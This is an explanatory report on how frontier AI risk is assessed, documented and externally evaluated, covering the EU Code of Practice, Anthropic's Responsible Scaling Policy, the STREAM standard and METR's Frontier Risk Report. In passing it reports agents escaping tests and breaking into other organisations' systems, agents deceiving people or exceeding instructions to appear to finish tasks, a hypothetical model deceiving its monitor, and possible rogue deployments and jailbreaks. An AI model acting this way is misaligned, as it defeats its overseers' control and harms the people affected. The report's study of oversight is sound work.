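A signatory must have qualified outsiders test the model for each systemic risk, alongside its own tests. These outsiders must not depend on the company for money or management, and they need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and good information security. They cannot veto a release, and the company only has to explain whether and how their work informed its decision.

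A company does not need them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must know the reference model well and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The reference model must also have gone on the market before the Code came out, or have passed a full risk assessment and had its Model Report sent to the AI Office. The newer model must have no materially different way of causing the harm, score no higher on relevant benchmarks, and have no known difference in design or safeguards that would materially raise the risk. The company may disregard small gains in capability if they don't materially increase the risk.

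This exception should rarely apply to a new flagship, because a model worth launching usually scores higher than the last one. But companies apply it one risk at a time. If Heron's successor wrote much better code but was no better at biology, it would need outside tests for cyberattacks but not for biological weapons. That seems reasonable, and so does exempting a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested.

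Small gains could add up, though. Suppose four successive models each score two points more than the last on a biology benchmark, and the company calls each gain minor. The fourth would score eight points above the last model that outsiders tested. The Code does not clearly prevent this, because a model that passed the company's own full assessment can become the next reference. The company has to justify the comparison in the Model Report, so catching the trend depends largely on the AI Office. If a reference model later loses that status, the company has six months to find another or run the tests it skipped. Meanwhile, the newer model can apparently stay on sale unless the company finds its risks unacceptable as well.

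The other exception applies when a company searched early for a qualified evaluator but could not appoint one. Samwald and colleagues give a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, but it chooses how much to allow.

How easily a company can claim that it found no evaluator depends on the terms it offers. The Code sets no minimum fee, and a company could impose security conditions that few evaluators can meet. Timing also matters. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, and adding the search brings the total to about eight weeks. A company that opened its call a month before launch would leave almost no time for the tests, and the AI Office could reject such a search as too late. The AI Office should also be sceptical of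 a company that found nobody to test for cyberattacks, since government institutes and private evaluators already do this. The excuse is more believable for harmful manipulation, where there are probably fewer specialists.

### A full report for the office, a summary for the public

Only national security law can justify redacting the AI Office's copy of the report. The public is entitled only to a summary, which signatories publish "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", after removing anything that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary includes high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and safeguards. Signatories don't have to publish one for a "similarly safe" model.

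This lets a company tell the regulator exactly where its biological filter fails without telling everybody else. It can also hand over raw test samples and plans for future models. But independent scientists cannot find the mistakes in a report they never see, and the summary does not have to include the company's reasons for accepting the risk. California's public transparency report partly makes up for this for large developers that also release models there, because they cannot skip it by deciding that a summary is unnecessary.

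Checking the full version therefore falls largely to the AI Office's staff. In 2025 the Code's chairs wanted the office to have 100 people in its safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. A year later it had 145 staff, including 38 in the safety team and 34 in the compliance team, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission has proposed 38 more staff for the office, subject to the 2027 budget.

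### Objections to the drafts

CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, objected in March 2025 that the third draft's outside risk assessments were burdensome and its disclosure rules threatened trade secrets. Meta refused to sign the final version that July, saying it created legal uncertainty and included measures that went well beyond the Act.

The final text partly addresses the first two complaints. It keeps outside evaluation, with the exceptions above, and requires evaluators who need confidential information to agree to protect it. Companies can refer to documents they have already filed, and can cover several models in one report if the assessments are inseparable. Small and medium-sized companies can give less detail. Trade secrets stay out of the public summary, and the AI Office has a legal duty of confidentiality.

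Meta's complaint has some basis, since Article 55 requires companies to evaluate their models but does not say that outsiders must do it. A company that thinks the Code goes too far can comply with the Article in another way, as Meta has to.

Some legislators thought the drafters had conceded too much. Seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final Code requires companies to consider such risks, but they are not among the four that every company must analyse.

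### Enforcement since August 2026

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act in force since July 2026, seems not to have changed these duties. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. It also gave the AI Office sole oversight of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains. The office's powers over the models themselves took effect on schedule on 2 August.

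The AI Office can now request information, test a model, require a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Heron's developer has revenues of $2 billion, so its maximum fine would be $60 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

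The EU's procedural rules go much further than any of the American state laws. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets officials demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and have the company switch off logs that would show what they tested. They can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. In urgent cases, they can order temporary measures before opening formal proceedings, such as keeping a model off the market. A company facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

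The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked companies whose models pose systemic risk extra questions on Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By 1 September the Commission had written to more than 30 companies, which it did not name (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026).

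In October the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude had attacked three organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings against both companies could open in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent the requests and was assessing the replies.

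Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not "testing in real world conditions", as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Commission could argue that a test which reaches real companies' systems is no longer exempt. The developers could reply that they never meant the tests to leave a closed environment. Both companies signed a Code that calls for risk assessment throughout development, but a voluntary code cannot widen the Act, so the Commission would still have to show a breach of the Act.

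## What a documented risk decision should contain

The EU's Code specifies what a documented risk decision must include when it goes to a regulator. The most complete rules that a company has written for itself are in section 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, effective July 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February under version 3.0 of the policy, is an example of such a document.

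### The contents, in order

1. Scope and coverage date. Name the models, including internal ones, and give the date on which the description was true. Anthropic allows at most 30 days between that date and publication, so that staff don't have to rewrite the analysis for every late change. If an internal model turns out to pose much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any model the company has publicly analysed, it owes a separate analysis within 30 days. Delaney, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, notes that companies run their best models internally for weeks before release, and offers a single reporting standard for that period that would serve California, New York and the EU.

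2. Threat models. Say who does what, how the model helps, and how much damage follows. Explain why these threats made the list and others did not. In February Anthropic chose four: sabotage by the model itself, automated research, known chemical and biological weapons, and novel ones. It looked for high damage combined with high likelihood, a clear role for AI beyond existing technology, and scenarios that stood up to comparison with history. Cyberattacks are not among the four, although the EU's Code obliges every signatory to analyse them and Anthropic restricted Mythos two months later because of its hacking skill. The company deals with legal requirements that go beyond its policy in separate documents, so a reader who has only the Risk Report has only part of the picture.

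3. Evidence. Give the test results for each model, from inside and outside the company, and anything else that informed the assessment, such as how staff use the model. Say so when a result comes from a different model.

4. Safeguards and how well they work. This part has to include the exceptions. Anthropic described the classifiers that block dangerous answers about biology, then disclosed that one life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions, that a few hundred other users had them, and that cleared US government staff could use its models without the classifiers. On effectiveness, it knew of no publicly available "universal jailbreak" (a reusable trick for getting past the safeguards) since May 2025. But the ones it had found privately, through paid hackers and outside testers, had taken longer to fix than it had hoped.

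5. Residual risk, for each threat and overall. Anthropic put it in words: "very low but not negligible" for sabotage and known weapons, "very low" for automated research, and low with substantial uncertainty for novel weapons. Readers will attach different probabilities to those phrases. A numerical range would help, even a wide one, provided the company explains where it came from.

6. Risk-benefit judgement. The February report relies mainly on what Anthropic can do by staying among the leading AI companies, such as developing safety methods that others can copy and advising governments. That reasoning could support almost any single release. A stronger entry would also name what this model offers that a delay or a more restricted version would not.

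7. Decision and decision-maker. State what the company will do, on what conditions, and which person decided. At Anthropic the chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer" decide.

8. Dissent. Section 3.3 does not call for it, although Anthropic sends internal feedback to its board along with the report. If a report has no place for dissent, an outside reader cannot tell whether everyone agreed or nobody asked.

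9. Conditions that would reopen the decision. Section 3.3 asks only for plans to keep monitoring the risk. For sabotage, Anthropic went further in February and listed the assumptions behind its argument, each with an event that would undermine it. One such event is a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a hidden harmful task without a monitor noticing. Another is the use of a new model in a sensitive setting where fewer than 25 technical staff can see what it is doing. Employees could notice either of these and object.

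10. Departures from the last report. Anthropic requires an account of safeguards that changed or lapsed, even temporarily, of internal models put to use between reports, and of missed goals. In February it disclosed that it had given less priority to scanning conversations after the fact, which it had listed as a safeguard in May 2025, because the results were not useful enough to act on. Anyone still relying on the 2025 document would have counted a protection that had mostly gone.

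### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish

OpenAI's published promise is shorter. In the passage quoted in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI says it will publish the scope of its testing, the capability results for each category of risk it tracks, its reasons for deploying the model, and any other facts that were decisive. The passage does not mention a comparison of risks with benefits, internal disagreement or changes since the previous report.

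Google DeepMind's framework has steps similar to Anthropic's. According to Samadi's *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, the company runs early-warning tests, assesses the risk before safeguards, applies safeguards, assesses the remaining risk and decides whether to accept it. But outsiders can follow these steps only as far as the company publishes them. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind published chemical and biological test scores alongside those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not how dangerous it had become.

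Both companies publish mainly when they release a model, whereas Anthropic reports on a schedule and covers all its public models at once. Anthropic's approach suits threats that build up across a company, such as heavy internal use of AI for research. A report published at release is better for a reader who wants to know about one new model, which may be why Anthropic still publishes system cards.

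### One chain of reasoning

The shortest full argument in the February report concerns the threat from automated research. AI systems could take over most or all of the research in fields such as energy, cyberwarfare or AI itself. Progress could then become so fast that one state gains overwhelming power, or that people lose control of the systems doing the work. Anthropic used AI research as its early proxy because it understands that field best.

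The argument has three steps. Harm of this kind requires a model that can automate nearly everything human researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6, the company's most capable model at the time, could not yet do the job of even an entry-level researcher. So the risk was very low. Safeguards play almost no part in this, and the conclusion therefore depends on the second step, for which Anthropic gave five pieces of evidence:

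- On the hard part of a software engineering benchmark, Opus 4.6 solved about 21 of 45 problems on average.
- On one internal set of AI research tasks, it reached or came close to the maximum on most of them.
- On a second internal set it scored 0.613. A score below 0.6 would have ruled out that it matched an entry-level researcher.
- None of 16 technical staff thought it more likely than not that, with three months of work on its tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher.
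- The company's best estimate was that AI progress had been fairly steady over the past year, though it had low confidence in this.

Neither internal set of tasks could rule out the ability any longer. The software benchmark still showed a limit, but fixing software is only part of research. The conclusion therefore rested mainly on the survey, which asked a coarse yes-or-no question. An employee who saw a 40% chance that the model could replace a junior colleague would have answered no, so the sixteen who answered no could still have been quite worried. The same employees estimated that their own productivity had risen by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, so at least half of them thought Claude had at least doubled their output.

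The conclusion has more support than this suggests. An entry-level researcher is a much lower bar than a whole research staff, so a model that fails to reach it is some way from the real danger. Anthropic's staff also gave concrete reasons. Opus 4.6 could not manage itself through a vague, week-long task, and it didn't know the organisation well enough to set priorities. In a later version of its policy, Anthropic pointed out that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the pace of progress. The company admitted in February that the conclusion was getting harder to demonstrate with concrete tests.

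Anthropic had set a threshold of 0.6 and the model crossed it, but Anthropic still rated the risk "very low". A reader could fairly ask what score would have changed that rating. The rating may well have been right, but the tests no longer supported it, and METR's reviewers found the case for it inadequate.

### What a reader needs to check a test result

That question is one of 28 criteria in STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks in the documents that accompany a model. McCaslin and colleagues drew it up in 2025 with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society. On each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum requirements and a full point for meeting all of them. Only information in the report itself counts. The table gives the criteria that matter most to someone checking a result.

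| Detail | Minimum | Full credit also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which versions the testers used, whether one matches the released model, and which safeguards were on | An estimate of the difference in ability, if they tested only another version |
| Tools and effort | How testers prompted the model, how they sampled its answers, and what tools and supporting software it had | Details of these methods, with limits on time or length of output |
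| Trials and uncertainty | Summary scores with a confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs |
| Human baseline | How many people took the test, their qualifications, scores, time and resources | How the testers recruited and motivated them, the uncertainty in their scores, and any differences from the model's test |
| What would have changed the conclusion | The results or other evidence that would have done so | Whether the company registered this beforehand, in public or with a credible third party |
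| Time to interpret results | Some statement of how long staff had before release | A rough figure |

A company with no human baseline must explain why and offer another comparison. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing a model only with other models can produce a "ratcheting" effect, in which small gains from one model to the next add up unnoticed. The same could happen under the EU's "similarly safe" exception.

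In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the STREAM standard to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports were written before STREAM existed and were among the most detailed at the time. Of the 23 criteria counted, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one report, and the other seven were met by none. In particular, no report gave an example question, a full account of how testers had drawn out the model's ability, or a concrete result that would have overturned the conclusion.

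The omissions can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which models picked one correct answer from a list, which looks like no progress. SecureBio, which designed the test, later gave both models a harder version that required picking every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to Google DeepMind's chart for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The model had beaten the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others, though on one test the experts had taken the harder version.

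The February Risk Report shows why the model version and the uncertainty matter. Anthropic had given people two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those using Claude without safeguards scored 63%, give or take 13 points, and those with only the internet scored 25%. The first score is about 2.5 times the second, below the company's threshold of 2.8 times. But if the 13 points mark a confidence interval, its upper end is 76%, which is about three times the control group's score and above the threshold. The trial also used Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic had not repeated it with the stronger Opus 4.6. Anthropic labelled the result clearly. It had already given both models its stricter protections, so a higher score would probably not have changed its decision. A company that used the same figure to justify weaker protections would deserve much more suspicion.

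STREAM grades only how a test is reported, so a company could get full marks for perfectly describing a useless benchmark. It does not fully cover red-teaming or trials with people. A well-reported benchmark may also measure the wrong thing. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that the important question is how much more harm a person could do with a model than with conventional tools, and that current evaluations rarely measure this.

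Developers can meet the STREAM standard without publishing dangerous details. They can leave out such a detail if they show it to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement about it. The standard also doesn't demand much extra work, since McCaslin and colleagues found that many criteria take only a few sentences. Even so, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (July 2026) says that no single report meets the standard and cites this as evidence that companies' results are hard to compare.

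### When every attack fails

Red teams often report that they tried to get past a safeguard and failed. How reassuring this is depends on how many times they tried.

Suppose that each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability p. The chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the success rate is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

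If all 16 attempts fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 17%. If all 300 fail, the limit is about 1%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a success. Above about 30 attempts, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

The true rate may be far below the limit, or even zero. But a company that has seen only 16 failed attacks cannot rule out an attack that works about one time in six, and ten attempts at that rate would have an 85% chance of succeeding at least once. Even at a rate of 1%, fifty attempts would have a 39% chance. Attackers can usually try again, so a report should include the number of attempts its threat model allows them.

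The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent and as skilled as those of the attackers the company is worried about. If one tester rewords the same trick 300 times, that is closer to one independent attempt than to 300.

The same arithmetic applies loosely to Anthropic's survey. If the 16 employees had been a random sample of the technical staff, up to 17% of that staff could still have believed that Opus 4.6 met the bar. But Anthropic chose them to cover different kinds of work, so the real uncertainty is harder to calculate.

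### The same decision, recorded badly and well

Heron's developer has found that the model could help a novice make a pathogen, has built a filter, and now wants to release Heron to the public on 15 June 2027. A bad record of that decision might read:

> Our teams and outside experts tested Heron extensively. It performs strongly on scientific tasks but does not significantly increase the risk of biological misuse. Our safeguards are robust, and red-teamers found no universal way past them. Heron's abilities are similar to those of other leading models. The leadership team approves the release and will continue to monitor the situation.

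All of this could be true, but nobody could check it. "Found no universal way" could mean three attempts or 300. The statement also includes no named decision-maker and no event that would require the company to reconsider.

The better version below covers only the biological threat. Cyberattacks and loss of control would each need a separate record, and the loss-of-control record would include Heron's deception of the monitoring system in March.

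| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Heron, build of 24 May 2027, for public release on 15 June. Facts correct on 8 June. |
| Threat | One to three people with science degrees, $20,000 and six months try to grow and spread a known pathogen. Heron talks them through laboratory work that would otherwise defeat them. |
| Evidence | 40 novices with unfiltered Heron scored 58% on a planning task, and 40 with only the internet scored 31%. The difference is 27 points (95% interval: 18 to 36). On 3 May we told an outside institute that 15 points or more would mean Heron had crossed our threshold. It has. The trial used an earlier build; the release build scores one point higher on our biology benchmark. |
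| Safeguards | A filter blocks dangerous biology answers. Outside testers made 300 independent attempts of up to eight hours each. None got a usable protocol, so the upper limit is 1% per attempt. Two got partial answers. We changed the filter on 1 June, and 60 new attempts failed completely. 212 vetted biologists use Heron without the filter. |
| Residual risk | Low but not negligible. Our six advisers put the yearly chance that Heron makes a deadly attack possible at between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 500. Most of it comes from theft of the weights by a state, which our security would probably not stop. |
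| Benefits | In a pilot, 14 laboratories found errors in their experiments about twice as fast. We considered releasing Heron with all biology switched off, which would have lost this benefit and left the risk of theft unchanged. |
| Decision | The chief executive approved the release on 11 June, with the filter on for everyone except the vetted biologists. The safety team had the full results for seven days. |
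| Dissent | The head of biosecurity asked for two more weeks. Sixty failures against the changed filter give an upper limit of 5%, not 1%. The chief executive overruled her because the change only made the filter stricter. |
| Reopen if | Someone publishes a method that beats the filter on three of our ten test questions; the filter fails for more than an hour; vetted users exceed 500; or an update adds five points on the biology benchmark. In the first two cases we suspend all biology answers the same day. |
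| Departures | In our last report we promised to fix any bypass within seven days. Two fixes took 12 and 15 days. |

This record gives critics far more information, and some will conclude that the chief executive was wrong. The head of biosecurity has a good point, because a change that closes one gap in a filter can open another. A well-documented decision can still be a bad one, but this record lets the board, a regulator or an outside reviewer see exactly where it is weak and ask for another 240 attempts.

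### "Others' models already pose this risk"

The bad record also implies that releasing Heron makes little difference because it is "in line with" other leading models. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis, in which a company argues that its own systems pose relatively less risk, given the risks that other AI systems unavoidably pose.

Suppose existing models create a 2% chance of a catastrophic attack each year, and Heron would raise it to 2.1%. Heron's developer can truthfully call its marginal risk of 0.1 percentage points small, but the public would still face a total risk of 2.1% a year.

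The argument is sometimes sound. If anyone can already download an equally capable model without safeguards, keeping Heron off the market would protect hardly anybody. In trials of novices, researchers use similar reasoning when they give the control group internet access, because they want to measure what the model adds.

Marginal arguments have mattered more at Anthropic since it rewrote its policy in 2026. Its earlier promise to pause if safeguards were not ready, described in GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, left little room for pointing to competitors. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions.

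The new policy does put conditions on the argument. If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own create a high absolute risk across the industry, and partly relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its Risk Report must cover four more subjects:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors, now and in the near future;
- how that comparison affected the risk assessment;
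- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models available or advancing the frontier;
- what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation.

Where the argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, whatever its competitors do. None of the additional requirements would have applied to the February report, because the company judged the risk low for all four threats on both measures.

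The four subjects are compulsory only if Anthropic itself decides the industry-wide risk is "high". If it called the risk moderate, it could rely on its competitors' behaviour without documenting any of these subjects.

The main objection to marginal arguments is that every company can make the same one. If five developers have equally dangerous models and an attacker needs only one, a single developer's withdrawal doesn't change the risk, because the attacker can use another model. Each developer can therefore correctly say that its marginal risk is zero. Yet the risk would disappear if all five withdrew, so five accurate documents would together have justified all of it. Anthropic answers that no company can solve this alone and that governments should regulate all of them, which is a reasonable but partial answer. It also explains why the policy requires an account of the company's lobbying.

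The word "unavoidably" is also a problem, because a developer influences what its competitors do. In the February report, Anthropic acknowledged that its work may speed up other companies, which can copy its models' outputs, infer its methods or attract investment because it has shown that the business can make money. Those companies may not have comparable safeguards. If Heron's release helps a rival catch up, and the developer then sells Heron's successor because the rival's model is already out, the developer is using a risk it helped create as an excuse.

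The comparison is also hard to verify. A company can test a competitor's public model, but it cannot see the competitor's internal models and may know little about how well the competitor protects its weights. A marginal argument for Heron would be much more convincing if the developer named the competitor's model, ran the same trial on both models, stated the absolute risk first, and promised to reconsider if the competitor improved its safeguards.

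Anthropic has made a promise of roughly that kind. It will match or exceed its competitors' overall protection, and delay its own models until it does, if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It has made a similar promise for when it is clearly in the lead. But it expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold.

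## How disclosure lets outside experts test a model

Outside experts can check a developer's claim only if they know exactly what the developer claimed, which version of the model the claim covers and how the developer tested it. Suppose Heron's developer writes that its filter blocks at least 99% of requests for help with growing a dangerous pathogen. A red team sends 400 independent requests of this kind, and 12 get through. If the filter let through only 1% of requests, 12 or more would get through in fewer than one in a thousand such tests, so the claim is probably wrong.

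The developer might object that the red team attacked an older filter, that many of the requests were textbook questions the filter is meant to allow, or that vague answers shouldn't count as failures. If the risk report specified the filter version, the kind of request and what counts as a failure, the two sides can settle these objections quickly. If it said only that the safeguards were "robust", nobody can tell whether the 12 bad answers the red team obtained show that the developer was wrong about anything.

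A precise document also helps a red team choose its target. Heron's risk record shows that 212 vetted biologists use the model without the filter. A team with only a week might examine the vetting first, because anyone who gets through it doesn't need to beat the filter. But the worst weakness may be one the developer never thought of, and a team that only works through the document will miss it. Brundage and colleagues recommend borrowing from penetration testing, in which companies pay people to break into their computer systems. Those testers look for unexpected failures and combine small weaknesses rather than following a checklist.

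### Kinds of access, from least to most

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators had the same access as any customer at the end of 2025. With that access, they can test whether someone can get past the product's safeguards. But if the product doesn't answer a dangerous question, they can't tell whether the model lacked the knowledge or a safeguard stopped it. Any danger they find is also already in a product that customers can use. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that limits on the number of requests can leave evaluators with too little data.

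A developer can instead provide a version with the safeguards off. This is usually a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has not trained to refuse, with the surrounding filters disabled. Evaluators use it to estimate how much harm the model could do if every safeguard failed. They can also run the same requests with the filters on and off to measure how much protection the filters add.

The next level of disclosure is the model's reasoning traces, the working notes it writes before giving an answer. These can show that a model worked out an answer but didn't give it, or that it wrote that it might be in a test. They are useful only if they contain the model's difficult reasoning, which evaluators cannot establish from the traces alone. For an assessment of four companies in 2026, METR used information about the models' architecture to establish that they could not carry out long chains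 of reasoning without writing them down. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR explains that it also relied on statements that the companies had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Without this background, an evaluator would not know how far to trust the traces.

Access to a model's internals can be partial or full. With partial access, evaluators might see the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. An evaluator who can read the probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is without waiting for it to appear, but must know which answer to look for. Partial access can also include fine-tuning, which is further training on the evaluator's own data and sometimes reveals abilities that ordinary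 prompting misses.

Full access lets evaluators watch and change what happens inside a model as it runs. They can look for signs that it is deliberately underperforming, or for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes its behaviour. Charnock and colleagues think backdoors are very hard to find from outputs alone, even with all the training data. But the evidence for these methods comes from models whose weights anyone can download. As of January 2026, the same researchers knew of no outside evaluator who had tried them on a closed model.

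Non-public documents cover what querying a model cannot show, such as what went into the training data, which tools the finished product can use, how the safeguards work and what the company's own tests found. Companies vary enormously in how much they share. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. For a review of one of Anthropic's risk arguments, METR received five passages that were not in the public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

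Finally, evaluators can interview staff to verify the documents and to ask about things that nobody wrote down. According to Heron's record, the safety team had the full results for seven days before the decision, but only members of that team can say whether they had time to read them or whether anyone pressed them to agree. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments in 2025 concentrated on models and paid comparatively little attention to how companies govern risk.

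### How much access, and for how long

The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term, so Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outputs, reasoning traces, a version with safeguards off | Outline of training topics, standing instructions, tools and safeguards; brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Minor update or low-risk model |
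| 2 | Also word probabilities, fine-tuning and the filters' responses | Also detailed test methods and tool settings | At least 20 business days | Large gain in capability |
| 3 | Also full access to internals and filters | Also full test reports, transcripts and a breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days | Step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

They believe the leading companies could provide level 2 now. They worked from public information, so some companies may already provide more than is publicly known.

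In practice, outside evaluators have had much less time than even the first level calls for. They had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and another with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is enough to run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but usually not to write new tests for an unfamiliar ability or repeat a test that failed because of a software fault. Over a longer period, the developer may keep changing the model, so the evaluators may end up testing a version that nobody will use. A short second test on the final build would solve much of that problem.

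Deeper access can make up for some lost time, since evaluators need fewer samples if they can read the model's probabilities. More documents don't help in this way, because a team with five days has no time to read them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that an AI agent's measured ability changes when testers raise the usual cap on how much computing it may use. An outside evaluation should therefore state its computing budget alongside its dates.

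### Legal protection for testers

A researcher who tests a public model without the developer's agreement takes a legal risk. Terms of use commonly forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so the researcher could lose the account or face a legal claim. California's whistleblower protections don't help, since they cover a developer's own employees. A tester with a contract is safer because the contract sets out what the tester may do. But it usually also requires confidentiality, so the tester may be less free to publish than a researcher without a contract.

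Brundage and colleagues call for "targeted safe harbours", under which governments and developers would protect good-faith safety research and auditing that follows established good practice. They also want someone to remain liable for any harm the testing causes. This is now a practical concern, because AI agents in one of AISI's own cyber tests in the summer of 2026 acted against real people and organisations. Those affected would have no remedy under a safe harbour that excused everything a tester's agent did, but they would have one if it covered only the act of probing a safeguard.

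### Reporting a weakness and repairing it

In ordinary software security, the person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes the finding. In September 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examined how far this approach could work for AI safeguards. An important difference is that a repaired filter may block one version of a request but miss the next, so the people who found the weakness need to test the repair.

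According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic gave two government bodies, AISI and its American counterpart, several versions of their safeguards, along with details of the safeguards' design, known vulnerabilities and the filters' scores. Testers can compare the versions to see whether a fix worked and whether it introduced a new vulnerability.

If a red team finds a way past Heron's filter, publishing it immediately would help attackers, but never publishing it would leave customers and other researchers unaware that the filter failed. The contract could set a date after which the team may describe the weakness in general terms, whether or not the developer has fixed it. The description should include the number of attempts before and after any repair.

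An accurate claim about safeguards can become outdated. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A developer that had reported a month earlier that nobody had found a universal jailbreak would have needed to recheck that claim.

### Who controls publication

Developers usually give outsiders non-public access under individually negotiated, confidential contracts. Brundage and colleagues report that a developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessment. Some system cards don't name the evaluators. If a developer commissions five evaluations and can block the publication of any of them, a reader who sees two favourable ones doesn't know what the other three found.

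A company can reasonably ask to remove secrets from an outside evaluator's report and to correct errors in it. But the power to approve the whole report also lets the company block conclusions it dislikes. METR has worked under agreements that required it to submit certain evaluation reports for this kind of approval.

AI companies could also influence evaluators by funding them. METR relies mainly on donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies, and cannot take donations from employees of frontier AI companies. However, it uses significant amounts of free access to these companies' models. METR could keep operating without any one company's cooperation, but it could not assess that company's unreleased models.

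### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR obtained better terms for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which it published in May. It wanted to know whether AI agents working inside the leading companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission, and how hard it would be to stop one. The exercise went as follows:

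1. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to take part in an assessment covering 16 February to 16 March 2026.
2. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw reasoning traces.
3. Each supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going.
4. METR tested the models and combined the results with public evidence and incidents that companies had reported to it privately. Its work on capabilities drew on six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks.
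5. METR wrote a private report for each company.
6. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose. They could have facts removed or made anonymous.
7. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date. They could comment but had no right to approve it. METR made minor corrections and added some information.

METR organised the evidence under means, motive and opportunity. Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategy and stealth. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish or appear to finish. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. The companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions but varied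 in quality. A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring and found weaknesses, though METR judged that current models would find them very hard to exploit.

METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep one going against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected this to change within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

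With deeper access, METR says it could put an upper limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects had needed. The assessment also covered whole companies at a point in time, rather than one model at launch, so it included internal systems that California and New York do not require companies to report on publicly.

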